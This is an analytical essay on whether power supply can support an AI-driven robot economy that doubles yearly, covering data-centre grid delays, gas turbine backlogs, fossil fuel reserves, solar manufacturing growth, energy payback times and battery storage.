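Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* reports that waits for high-power transformers have reached as much as five years, and that close to half of the American data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation. A transformer does not take five years to build, so the wait is presumably mostly time in a queue, which more transformer factories could shorten. But in an economy that doubled every year, those factories would have to expand well before everything else.

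Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that a large nuclear plant takes a decade to build and an efficient gas plant about two years. Dubach reports in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that waits for the largest gas turbines have since reached six years. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, held an auction to secure enough power plants for 2028/29 and fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement.

Permits affect both power lines and data centres. Aschenbrenner argues that environmental reviews, utility regulation and federal rules on transmission extend projects from a few years to a decade or more. Local opposition has also grown. In a Gallup poll cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* describes a planned 9 GW site in Utah that would use more electricity than the whole state. Lawsuits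 have delayed the project's start, and its backers now say it will begin with 1.5 GW.

### Whether power really limits AI

Aschenbrenner called power "probably the single biggest constraint" on the supply side, ahead of chips and money. Many analysts now agree. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* makes a similar argument, and SemiAnalysis expects generation to be a major bottleneck for data centres that rely on the grid.

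Companies have found ways to power data centres without relying on the grid. Colossus 2 runs mainly on its own gas turbines and batteries, with about 1.3 GW of generating capacity, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the owner put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, twice what developers of all kinds planned to add to the grid in 2026. How much of this capacity gets built depends on the supply of turbines and gas.

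Companies can afford expensive on-site power because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $35.8 billion by August, when its hardware could draw 946 MW. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs about $820,000 an hour. Electricity for the site would cost about $130,000 an hour at $100 per megawatt-hour, which is a high estimate. Leaving the equipment idle for a year to wait for a grid connection would waste about $7 billion, so paying two or three times the normal price for on-site power costs less than waiting.

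A data centre with flexible demand cuts its use when the grid is under most strain, so it could connect without waiting for as many new plants. Utilities build enough capacity to meet demand in a few peak hours, and American plants produce on average only about 500 GW from 1,340 GW of capacity, though not all of the rest is available on demand. Switching Colossus 2 off for 1% of the year would waste about $70 million in idle equipment, a hundredth of the cost of a year's delay. Flexible demand would not remove the need for transformers. It also helps less as data centres become a larger part of total demand, because once they use most of the spare power outside peak hours, further growth requires new plants.

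If electricity were the main limit everywhere, China should have many of the largest AI sites, but it has only three of the top 60 on Epoch's list, according to Liang. Epoch probably misses more sites in China than in America, but the gap still suggests that a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls restrict, has held China back more than power has. This may be changing. James (2026) reports in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that a Chinese company has finished a 1 GW site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it.

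Power shortages seem to delay American projects and raise their costs without yet setting the pace of AI growth. The size of the largest data centre has kept doubling every ten months. But AI companies have managed this partly by outbidding almost everyone else for power, which would hurt the rest of a robot economy. Aschenbrenner wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts, but an expansion that needs both chips and aluminium cannot solve its power problem by taking electricity from smelters.

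### What yearly doubling would require

If the robot economy, including its data centres, began with 1% of American generation, or 44 TWh, yearly doubling would be easy at first.

| Year | Electricity added that year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 TWh | Less than half of US growth in 2026 |
| 3 | 176 TWh | 1.5 times US growth in 2026 |
| 5 | 702 TWh | More than China added in 2024 |
| 7 | 2,810 TWh | Nearly two-thirds of all US generation in 2026 |

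The present starting point is less favourable, because data centres already use about 8% of American electricity, according to Goldman Sachs. Power companies would have to add about 360 TWh to double that use in a year, which is three times the growth in 2026, and 4,390 TWh to double the whole grid, which is 38 times that growth.

Plan A caps American computing capacity at 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Dean expects each H100-equivalent in chips made in 2027 to need about 550 watts, including cooling. If efficiency then improved 1.3-fold a year, the full allowance would draw about 740 GW in 2032, 1.5 times the current average output of all American power plants. To reach that level, data-centre demand would have to double every 17 months from 2026. That is slower than the record site has grown but much faster than the growth in total data-centre demand, which Goldman Sachs puts at about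 a third in 2026.

Announcements are poor evidence that such growth has begun, since companies often apply to several utilities for a project they will build only once, so completed capacity is a better measure. If the 36.3 GW scheduled for 2027 opened on time, yearly additions of data-centre capacity would have risen 2.7-fold in a year, the first sign that builders could keep up with something like yearly doubling. For yearly additions to keep doubling, total generation, including on-site plants, would then have to grow by about 230 TWh in 2027 and 460 TWh in 2028. Waits for transformers would also have to fall while orders rose, because otherwise the industry would only be finishing projects for which it already had equipment.

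## Natural gas, coal and oil

Gas is the usual first choice for adding a lot of round-the-clock power quickly. A gas turbine works like a jet engine driving a generator and turns around 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which raises the figure to about 60%. Such a plant needs a pipeline but no battery, and can stand next to the factory or data centre it powers. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, forecasts that gas turbines and engines will dominate new supply for AI for two to five years, because new nuclear plants and long transmission lines take five to ten years.

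Three things could limit growth based on gas: how much is in the ground, how much wells produce each year, and how many turbines factories can make. Turbine production is the tightest limit now, and the amount of gas in the ground is the loosest.

### The gas argument in Situational Awareness

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that American gas could power even the 100 GW cluster he projected. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for roughly 250 GW of combined-cycle plants. He estimated that another 100 GW would take about 1,200 new wells. A rig drills around three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them in under a year.

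Aschenbrenner's arithmetic holds up fairly well. A billion cubic feet of gas a day carries 12.7 GW of heat, so generating 100 GW of electricity at 60% efficiency takes about 13 billion cubic feet a day. His 1,200 wells, at 10 million cubic feet a day each, would supply 12 billion. American wells produced roughly 107 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, so supplying the cluster would require raising production by about 12%. The largest yearly increase on record, in 2018, was about 10 billion cubic feet a day. Output from each well declines over time, but if each yields 20 billion cubic feet over its life, about 240 new wells a year would maintain the cluster's supply, and seven rigs could drill them.

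The National Center for Energy Analytics also thinks the United States could expand gas production, pipelines and plants fast enough, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Aschenbrenner expected turbines to be harder to get than gas, though he thought 100 GW of plants "doable" for about $100 billion. His two-year estimate for building a gas plant has proved too optimistic.

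### Turbine output and order books

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. The figures below come from GE Vernova (2026) and Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026).

| Maker | Orders in mid-2026 | Output | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW a year, targeted for the third quarter of 2026 | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
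| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW in 2026 | Capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | No figure in gigawatts | Double its 2024 capacity |

If Mitsubishi and the smaller makers together deliver 15 GW a year, world output is about 50 GW a year, and the orders in the three order books equal more than four years of it. This output estimate may be too high, since GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, an annual rate of 12 GW, though shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

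Orders are growing much faster than output. GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog nearly doubled in nine months, from 62 GW at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 116 GW (Martucci, 2026). Martucci reports that the company is now taking reservations for 2031, and Jaffe adds that it has already contracted more than half of that year's production. Siemens Energy's customers wait about three years. Fortune (2025) concluded from such waits that renewables and batteries would supply most new power for the rest of the decade, whatever they cost.

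GE Vernova's 116 GW gas turbine backlog consists of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations, which customers pay for to hold a place in the queue (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). A rich enough AI company could buy some of those places from other customers, but that would not add to the world's supply of turbines.

GE Vernova's plan to go from 20 to 30 GW in about four years is growth of 11% a year, or a doubling every seven years. That is far too slow for a robot economy, but it reflects what the company expects to sell more than what it could build. Its factories have installed about 325 new machines, and much of the further expansion will fit inside existing buildings. An analyst Jaffe cites thinks the 30 GW depends on future orders becoming firm. Mitsubishi's finance chief says that doubling capacity does not mean the company wants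 to book twice as many orders immediately.

Turbine makers have reason to be careful about adding capacity. In the largest past boom, American power companies opened roughly 10 GW of gas plants in 1999 and about 57 GW in 2002, a doubling every 14 months. Orders then collapsed, and the industry spent much of the past decade with too much capacity, according to Turbomachinery Magazine.

The boom shows that supply to one country can grow nearly as fast as the scenarios require, at least for three years. It is weaker evidence about world output, because makers could send turbines to America that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Blades could also limit turbine production, as reducers could limit robot production, because many of the hottest blades are cast as single crystals of metal and few companies can do this well. New suppliers may help a little. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S.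 Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the American market as the three large companies expand.

### How many doublings gas could power

Suppose again that the robot economy starts with 1% of American electricity, an average of 5 GW, and doubles every year. The table shows the case in which all its new power comes from combined-cycle plants. Gas turbines totaling 50 GW can support at most 75 GW of these plants, because steam turbines supply a third of the power. Running 90% of the time, the plants would average 67 GW.

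| Year | Average power added | Share of a year's world turbine output | Rise in gas use, billion cubic feet a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 GW | 7% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 20 GW | 30% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 80 GW | 120% | 10.5 |
| 7 | 320 GW | 480% | 42 |

In the fifth year, the robot economy would need more gas turbines than the world makes. In practice the shortage would come earlier, because other customers have already booked most of the turbines. Doubling turbine output would delay the shortage by one year, but by then gas production would also be a problem. The increase in gas production needed in the fifth year would roughly equal the US record for a one-year increase, and the sixth year would need twice that.

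Less efficient machines could get around the turbine shortage. Car factories make tens of millions of petrol engines a year, and these can run on gas with modest changes. If 50 million of them each drove a generator at a steady 20 kilowatts, they would supply 1,000 GW, about twice the average output of all American power plants. Most would wear out within a year or so of continuous use. They would also waste about 70% of the fuel's energy, so they would burn some 260 billion cubic feet of gas a day, nearly two-thirds of world production. The scenarios also need the same factories to make robots. Still, the estimate suggests that a determined builder could overcome the turbine shortage within a few years, though gas would then be in short supply.

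### How much fuel a second economy would take

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers the longer-term question of how much fuel it would take to build a second copy of all of today's buildings, machines and infrastructure. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, but nearly all the oil ever extracted has been burned, much of it in cars and heating. Copying today's capital would require only the portion of that oil that went into making it.

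Binder uses investment, which has averaged about 25% of world GDP, to estimate how much of the oil extracted so far went into the capital that exists now. The industries that make capital goods use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the rest of the economy, which would put their share of past oil at 38 to 50%. Binder uses a third, presumably because some of the capital has since worn out. People had extracted about 1,570 billion barrels by the end of 2024, so roughly 500 billion went into existing capital.

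A second capital stock would therefore take another 500 billion barrels of oil, plus what vehicles, furnaces and chemical plants use during construction. Binder puts the total at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than anyone could extract with present technology. Oil shale, a rock that yields oil only when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion, but extracting it would require several times the present capital cost and yield little net energy.

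Gas lasts longer than oil because people have used only 16% of the recoverable gas, compared with 51% of the recoverable oil. Binder assumes that a quarter of the gas used so far went into existing capital and that each further copy of that capital would take 75 trillion cubic metres in all. Cumulative use would reach 48% of recoverable gas with an economy five times today's size and 88% with one ten times today's size. He therefore expects gas to become tight when the economy is about eight to ten times its current size.

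Coal has no comparable limit. People have mined about 400 billion tonnes, and recoverable resources exceed 10,000 billion. Coal would cost more to mine as production moved underground. Underground miners in Appalachia produce 2.4 tonnes an hour, compared with 29 at the surface mines of Wyoming's Powder River Basin. Binder expects coal mines to need four times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times as large. Cheap robot miners would offset part of the added cost.

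The share of past fuel that went into making existing capital is the least reliable number in the calculation. One reader of Binder's series objected that making capital goods relies less on oil than on other fuels, so the share for oil may well be lower. The table halves the shares for both fuels but leaves the fuel burned during construction unchanged.

| | Binder's shares | Half those shares |
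|---|---|---|
| Oil for a second capital stock, billion barrels | 700–1,000 | 450–750 |
| Oil for a fivefold economy, billion barrels | 2,500–3,500 | 1,500–2,500 |
| Largest economy the remaining oil could build | 2.7–3.4 times today's | 3.4–5 times today's |
| Gas used by the time of a tenfold economy | 88% of the total | 70% of the total |

Halving the share makes a second capital stock fairly comfortable and puts a fivefold economy at the limit of what is possible. But the gain is only a third to just over half of a doubling, which takes four to seven months in an economy that doubles every year. Even a large error in Binder's assumption would therefore hardly change the date.

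A bigger weakness is that Binder assumes copying today's capital would take as much fuel as building the original did. Steelmaking and other industries have since become more efficient, so it should take less. For simplicity, he also scales up the whole economy, although a robot economy would mostly copy mines, factories and power plants. Both points suggest that the fuels would last somewhat longer than he estimates.

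Yearly production is a much tighter limit than the total in the ground. The world extracts about 37 billion barrels of oil a year, so 700 to 1,000 billion barrels is 19 to 27 years of present output. The gas for a second capital stock is about 18 years of output. To build that stock in one year, oil and gas companies would first have to expand production about twentyfold. Binder's cost curve for oil steepens above 110 million barrels a day, only a tenth more than today's output. There may be enough gas for three doublings of the world economy, but yearly doublings would require an enormous expansion of drilling and pipelines.

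### Synthetic fuels

The same reader pointed out that oil need not come from wells. Chemical plants can turn coal or gas into a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then use a catalyst to convert it into diesel and other liquids. Germany did this with coal during the Second World War, and Sasol has done it in South Africa for decades. Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said his limit applies to today's production methods. He mentioned hydrogen and fuels made from captured carbon dioxide as further options.

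Replacing oil with liquids made from natural gas would be difficult because of the scale required. Shell's Pearl plant in Qatar, the largest of its kind, makes about 140,000 barrels a day and cost around $19 billion. Replacing the present 100 million barrels of oil a day would take some 700 such plants, at a cost of about $13 trillion. A robot economy could perhaps afford that after a few doublings, but it would have to start building before oil ran short.

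Making liquids from gas would also use up the gas sooner, and the conversion keeps only about 60% of the fuel's energy. If the robot economy used the remaining oil first and then made the rest of its liquids from gas, Binder's figures imply that both fuels would run out when the economy reached five to six times its present size. His estimate that gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size holds only if something other than gas replaces the oil. Coal could replace it, because a tonne yields up to about two barrels of liquids. A tenfold economy would then need at least 2,000 billion to 3,200 billion tonnes of coal for liquids, which is well within coal resources but two to three times the proved reserves.

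### Emissions from the coal route

AI Frontiers argues that the climate, not the fuel supply, ultimately limits fossil-fuelled growth. A rough calculation supports this. Each tonne of coal releases about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. Binder puts the coal in existing capital at 130 billion tonnes, so a tenfold economy needs another nine times that amount, or 1,170 billion tonnes. Burning this coal would add about 1.1°C to existing warming. Replacing the missing oil with coal would add another 1.8 to 2.9°C.

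Running the expanded economy on coal power would add to the climate damage every year. Coal plants emit nearly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If they supplied ten times the world's present electricity, they would emit about 300 billion tonnes a year. That is roughly eight times today's emissions from all fossil fuels, and it would warm the planet by more than 0.1°C annually.

Warming from these emissions would not physically stop the factories during the first few doublings, because most of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide takes about a decade to appear. By then, an economy that doubled every year would be a thousand times larger. Climate change would limit growth only if governments, or whoever controls the robots, chose to avoid the damage. China opened roughly 80 GW of coal plants in 2025, more than the world's output of gas turbines, so a country that wanted to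 expand quickly would have the equipment to do it with coal.

The alternative is to electrify everything, which Binder finds would slow growth at today's costs. In his model, one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, so the economy needs only 42% more electricity than before. But renewable plants need more capital per unit of output than the present mix does, and batteries add to the cost. His three-to-one ratio is about right for replacing engines with motors but too high for furnaces and chemical plants, where electricity often saves much less fuel. The slowdown could therefore be larger than he calculates unless solar panels and batteries become much cheaper.

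## Solar power: how fast manufacturing has grown and how fast it could

Solar panel manufacturing has grown faster, and for longer, than manufacturing for any other large power source. Companies installed about 0.3 GW of panels worldwide in 2000 and nearly 700 GW in 2025. That is eleven doublings in 25 years, or an average of one every 2.2 years, though the pace has varied a lot.

| Period | Yearly installations at start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
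|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 0.3 to 17 GW | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 2010–2022 | 17 to 240 GW | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 2022–2023 | 240 to 460 GW | 93% | 1.1 years |
| 2023–2025 | 460 to 700 GW | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 2025–2026 | 655 to 556 GW | −15% | none |

The 2025 figure of 700 GW is the upper estimate in *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026), a fact sheet from IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's research programme on solar panels. The 2022 and 2023 figures are calculated from growth rates that IEA PVPS reports, and the 2000 and 2010 figures are rounded industry totals. The last row uses a forecast from the research firm BloombergNEF, which counts fewer installations in 2025 than IEA PVPS does.

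In *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, Jäger-Waldau (2026) estimates that factories made 878 GW of solar cells in 2025, and that output had grown 29.6% a year since 2014. At that rate, output doubles every 2.7 years. Between 2000 and 2014, it doubled about every 1.9 years, from a very small base.

The solar industry has come close to doubling yearly only for short periods. European subsidies more than doubled world installations in 2010, and a boom in China nearly doubled them in 2023.

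### Factories, panels and delivered power

Solar figures in gigawatts can refer to factory capacity, factory output, installed panels or the power those panels deliver, and the largest of these figures is about twenty times the smallest.

| Quantity in 2025 | GW |
|---|---|
| Panels that factories could have made | 1,635 |
| Cells they did make | 878 |
| Panels installed | 605–698 |
| Average power from the newly installed panels | about 85 |

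The last row is an estimate based on the whole fleet. According to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), solar panels generated about 2,800 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 320 GW from a fleet whose capacity averaged about 2,600 GW over the year, so the capacity factor was 12%. Large farms in sunny places have much higher capacity factors, but the fleet includes millions of rooftops in cloudy countries. Even at 12%, a year's new panels deliver more power on average than the 67 GW that a year's worldwide production of gas turbines could support.

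Estimates of installations differ partly because some countries report the capacity of the panels and others report the capacity of the grid connection. Jäger-Waldau says the panels can have up to twice the capacity of the connection. The gap between cells made and panels installed reflects unsold stock and uncounted installations. For example, African countries imported more than 18 GW of panels in 2025, while BloombergNEF counted 9.2 GW of new solar in sub-Saharan Africa.

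Many solar factories are partly idle. Factories cast purified silicon, called polysilicon, and slice it into wafers, which they turn into cells and assemble into panels. At the end of 2025 polysilicon plants could supply 1,763 GW a year, wafer factories 1,358 GW and cell factories 1,584 GW. Wafers were the tightest stage, and running every wafer line would have raised output by 55%. Jäger-Waldau cautions that many of the idle lines are old and probably can't compete. Manufacturers might still run them if the economy badly needed more power.

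This spare capacity is large compared with the early needs of a robot economy. In the earlier example, one that starts with 1% of American electricity and doubles every year adds 80 GW of average power in its fifth year. The idle wafer lines could make another 480 GW of panels a year, which would deliver an average of 96 GW at a capacity factor of 20%. All the lines together could make enough panels each year to deliver 270 GW, which would cover the 160 GW added in the sixth year but not the 320 GW added in the seventh.

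### Why growth has stopped for now

Solar installations grew by 93% in 2023, about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, but they are falling in 2026. In August, BloombergNEF still expected 649 GW for the year, but by the end of November it had cut its forecast to 556 GW (Joule Post, *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters*, 2026). The IEA expects 547 GW, down from the 634 GW it counted for 2025 (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026). SolarPower Europe, an industry association, had expected a smaller fall, to 612 GW (TaiyangNews, *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*).

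China accounts for most of the fall. In June 2025 its government replaced fixed payments for solar power with competitive auctions. Midday prices then collapsed in provinces that already had many panels, and developers postponed projects that would no longer earn the 6.5 to 8% return they require. BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to drop from 383 to 243 GW.

Policy has also turned against solar elsewhere. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) attributes the expected fall to policy changes in the United States and Pakistan as well as China. In 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for American solar by almost 40%. IEA's *Renewable electricity* attributes the cut to the early end of tax credits, restrictions on foreign suppliers and limits on building on federal land. A new American rule sets a minimum import price of $0.38 per watt, roughly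 three times what panels cost in Europe.

Grids are the more physical constraint. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) finds that in a growing number of countries, panel prices matter less than permits, grid connections and curtailment (switching solar farms off when the grid cannot use their power).

Panel makers have far more factories than they need. Much of the Chinese supply chain has lost money for three years (Huang, *China's solar slump deepens, raising warning signs for energy storage*, 2026). Production fell at every major stage in the first half of 2026 (*China's solar market heads for first annual contraction since 2019*, 2026). The Chinese government is now trying to stop companies from selling below cost (Caixin Global, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*, 2026).

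The slowdown happened because customers ran out of uses for power at noon, so it is weak evidence about how fast factories could make panels. A robot economy would create enormous new demand for electricity, but it would also have too much power at noon unless it ran its factories when the sun shone or stored the electricity for later.

### Past forecasts, costs and construction times

BloombergNEF expects 658 GW of solar installations in 2030 and the IEA expects 632 GW, both about the same as in 2025. The IEA forecasts 3.6 TW of new panels from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Such forecasts have a poor record. In 2009 the IEA expected world solar capacity to be 244 GW in 2030, a level it passed in 2016. China reached its 2030 target in 2024. The BloombergNEF analyst Jenny Chase and her colleagues write that most solar analysts seriously underestimated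 growth for nearly two decades, although in 2026 the forecasts were too high.

The errors came partly from underestimating how much costs would fall. Installing a solar plant cost 88% less in 2025 than in 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026). Over the same period, capacity rose sixtyfold, from about 40 to 2,393 GW. Costs therefore halved about once every 1.9 doublings of capacity. This rate is within the 1 to 2.5 doublings that Davidson and Hadshar found for hardware, and slightly faster than their range for energy industries.

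Solar costs have kept falling. In 2025 investors spent 11.5% less on solar than in 2024 and got 15% more capacity, so spending per watt fell by 23%. Some of that drop came from panel makers selling at a loss rather than from technical progress.

Chinese companies can usually build a cell or panel factory in about a year, while a polysilicon plant, which is a large chemical works, takes closer to two. If output doubled every year and polysilicon plants took two years to build, polysilicon makers would need three plants under construction for every one in operation. The first doubling would not require new polysilicon plants, because existing ones could already supply twice the cell output of 2025, but wafer makers would need about 30% more capacity.

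Money would not be an early limit either. The world invested $436 billion in solar power in 2025, about 0.4% of its GDP. Even if costs fell no further, three doublings would raise that share to only about 3%.

In the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Solar cell output has grown 1.3-fold a year over the long run, so the same multipliers would give growth of 1.8- to 2.9-fold a year, or a doubling time of 8 to 14 months. The faster half of that range seems optimistic because the solar industry is already large. But the industry would start with idle factories, so output could plausibly double about once a year for several years.

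### The energy limit on growth

Making panels takes energy, and the faster a solar fleet grows, the larger the share of its output that goes into making new ones. A fleet that delivers an average power *P* and grows at a continuous rate *r* must add *rP* of new power each year. If the energy payback time is *T* years, building each unit of new power takes *T* years of that unit's output. Construction therefore uses power of *rPT*, a share *rT* of the fleet's output.

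For yearly doubling, the growth rate *r* is 0.69 per year. If the payback time *T* is one year, the fleet uses 69% of its output for its own expansion, leaving 31% for robots, data centres, steelworks and everything else. If all its output went to expansion, the fleet would grow at its maximum rate of 1/*T*, so its doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.69*T*.

| Payback time | Share of output needed for yearly doubling | Fastest possible doubling |
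|---|---|---|
| 1.6 years | 111% (impossible) | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 69% | 8 months |
| 6 months | 35% | 4 months |
| 100 days | 19% | 10 weeks |
| 10 days | 2% | 1 week |

The solar industry is currently growing well within the limit. The world's solar fleet has tripled in four years, according to pv Europe, which is a continuous growth rate of about 27% a year. If a panel takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, building new panels at this rate takes energy equal to about 27% of what the fleet produces.

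Other power plants can also supply the energy to make panels for a while, as coal already does for many of China's panel factories. If panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, doubling the 2025 solar fleet would take 2,800 TWh, or 9% of the world's annual electricity. The second doubling would take 18% and the third 35%, so within a few years solar power would have to supply most of the energy for its own expansion.

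Most estimates of the energy payback time for today's silicon panels range from about half a year to a year and a half. Binder estimates about a year for large solar farms. Some of the variation is due to sunlight, since a panel with a capacity factor of 24% generates the energy used to make it twice as fast as the same panel at 12%.

Accounting makes a similar difference. Many studies credit each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity with the two and a half to three kilowatt-hours of fuel that a conventional plant would have burned to generate it. A payback of six months by this convention becomes 15 to 18 months if the panel gets credit only for the electricity it delivers. Studies also differ in whether they count only the panels or include the mounts, cables and inverters, which convert the panels' current into the form the grid uses.

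Binder's own calculation from American input-output tables gives a longer payback time of 1.6 years for electricity generation in an economy that runs on large solar farms instead of fossil fuels. The calculation counts only delivered electricity and includes every input along the supply chain. Other industries have payback times of weeks, so power generation limits growth far more than they do. Power generation alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year. The whole economy reaches 0.48 a year, doubling in 1.4 years, and at that rate power generation uses three-quarters of its output to reproduce itself.

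The same economy with today's mix of fuels grows at a rate of 1.15 a year and doubles in about seven months. This rate is faster than Binder's headline estimate because the calculation leaves out construction delays and the offices and other capital that only human workers need. If energy were free, growth would rise only to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steelworks would then limit it.

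Present solar technology therefore falls slightly short of supporting yearly doubling. An energy payback time of six months would leave 65% of the output for other uses during such growth. Engineers could achieve much of the reduction needed by putting panels in deserts and using less steel, glass and aluminium around them.

### A solar system that pays back in ten days

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how short the payback time could become with decades of engineering progress. Ordinary panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. That durability is of little use in an economy that doubles every few weeks, so he designs every part to last one year and makes it as light as he can.

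His panel is a plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs 0.1 kilograms per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a thickness of half a micrometre is enough. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared, which makes the panel a tandem cell. Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules. In a sunny place, that square metre delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates as much energy as was used to make it in 28 hours.

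Most of the energy needed to build a solar power system goes into the equipment that moves and stores the power. Copper cables and converters collect the power, aluminium lines carry it at high voltage, and iron-air batteries store it by turning iron ore into iron, then release it by letting the iron rust. For a system 1,000 kilometres from its users, the panels take 17% of the total energy, the cables, converters and lines take 64%, and the batteries take 19%.

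| System | Energy payback | Doubling time, with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the users, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Next to the users, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10 days | 16 days |

Storage shortens the payback time over long distances because a transmission line without it must carry the whole noon peak and so needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium.

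The doubling times are longer than the payback alone would allow because building factories also takes energy. In an economy growing at a rate *r*, the average machine has existed for only 1/*r*, so faster growth makes each product bear more of the cost of the factory. For the system in the last row, with *r* measured per day, Binder's numbers give

*r* × (10.4 + 154*r*) = 1.

The 10.4 is the payback time in days, and the 154*r* is what the factories add to it. The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and processing delays lengthen this to 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the doubling time without delays would be 32 days, so the result does not depend on factories needing less capital.

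Much of the rest does not exist yet.

| | Today | Binder's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Silicon behind glass, lasting 25 years or more | Perovskite tandem film, lasting one year |
| Storage | Mostly lithium batteries, returning 85–90% of the energy | Iron-air batteries, returning about 55% |
| Passage of materials through the supply chain | Weeks to months | Two or three days, without transport delays |
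| Building a factory | Six months to two years | Two to five weeks |

Perovskite tandems are the biggest technical gap. Small laboratory tandem cells have reached 28% efficiency, and Binder assumes 25% for a finished panel. But perovskites break down in moisture, heat and strong light, and nobody has shown that a thin film of them can last a year on open ground. A few companies sell panels with a perovskite layer on top of silicon, but these are as heavy as ordinary ones. The battery also needs a cheap catalyst that would have to work for a year, but engineers have tested it for only hundreds of hours.

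The payback time depends less on the exact panel than on the assumption that some light, cheap film will work. If the film took ten times as much energy to make as Binder estimates, the payback at 1,000 kilometres would rise only from 10 to 26 days.

The short delays are less certain, and Binder relied on the AI model Claude to estimate the size of each plant and how long robots would take to build it. He calculates that the shortest doubling time would still be about a month or less even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain, but real supply chains often have links that take months.

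Delays matter much less when the economy grows more slowly. Waiting a month for a system to start working raises its effective energy investment more than fourfold if the economy doubles every two weeks, but by only 6% if it doubles every year.

Binder's design therefore supports yearly doubling much more strongly than doubling in two weeks. Even if his payback estimate is too low by a factor of ten, yearly doubling would need only about a fifth of the fleet's output. He expects other things to limit faster growth, since robots, vehicles and computer chips have much longer supply chains than a solar farm.

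### Storage

Binder's earlier growth estimate of 0.45 a year for a solar economy included batteries that could run for four hours. One reader objected that four hours is far too short for reliable electricity. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

An economy that ran around the clock on solar power alone would need about 14 GWh of storage to supply a constant 1 GW through an ordinary night, including the weak light around dawn and dusk. Four hours of storage would provide only 4 GWh. Cloudy weeks and winters would require more storage, extra panels, long power lines or gas-fired backup plants.

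Building longer storage also uses energy that yearly doubling needs. If making a kilowatt-hour of lithium battery takes 250 kilowatt-hours of energy, a fairly typical estimate, 14 hours of storage adds about five months to the energy payback time. A payback time of one year becomes 1.4 years, and yearly doubling then takes 97% of the fleet's output, leaving 3% for everything else. A solar economy with today's silicon panels and lithium batteries therefore probably could not double every year, although it might double every two.

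Batteries are also scarcer than panels. Supplying power around the clock from the panels installed in 2025 would take about 1,200 GWh of storage, but the world installed 247 to 315 GWh that year, according to Jäger-Waldau. Battery installations grew by more than 50%, and at that pace they would reach 1,200 GWh a year in about four years. Makers of car batteries could shorten that time by selling to power companies.

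The cost is more manageable. New solar farms produce electricity for about $36 per megawatt-hour, and Jäger-Waldau calculates that moving 30% of it to other hours adds $22. A steady supply requires moving roughly 60% of the electricity, which would bring the total to about $80 per megawatt-hour. That is expensive for a smelter but cheap for a data centre full of costly chips, as with the gas turbines at Colossus 2.

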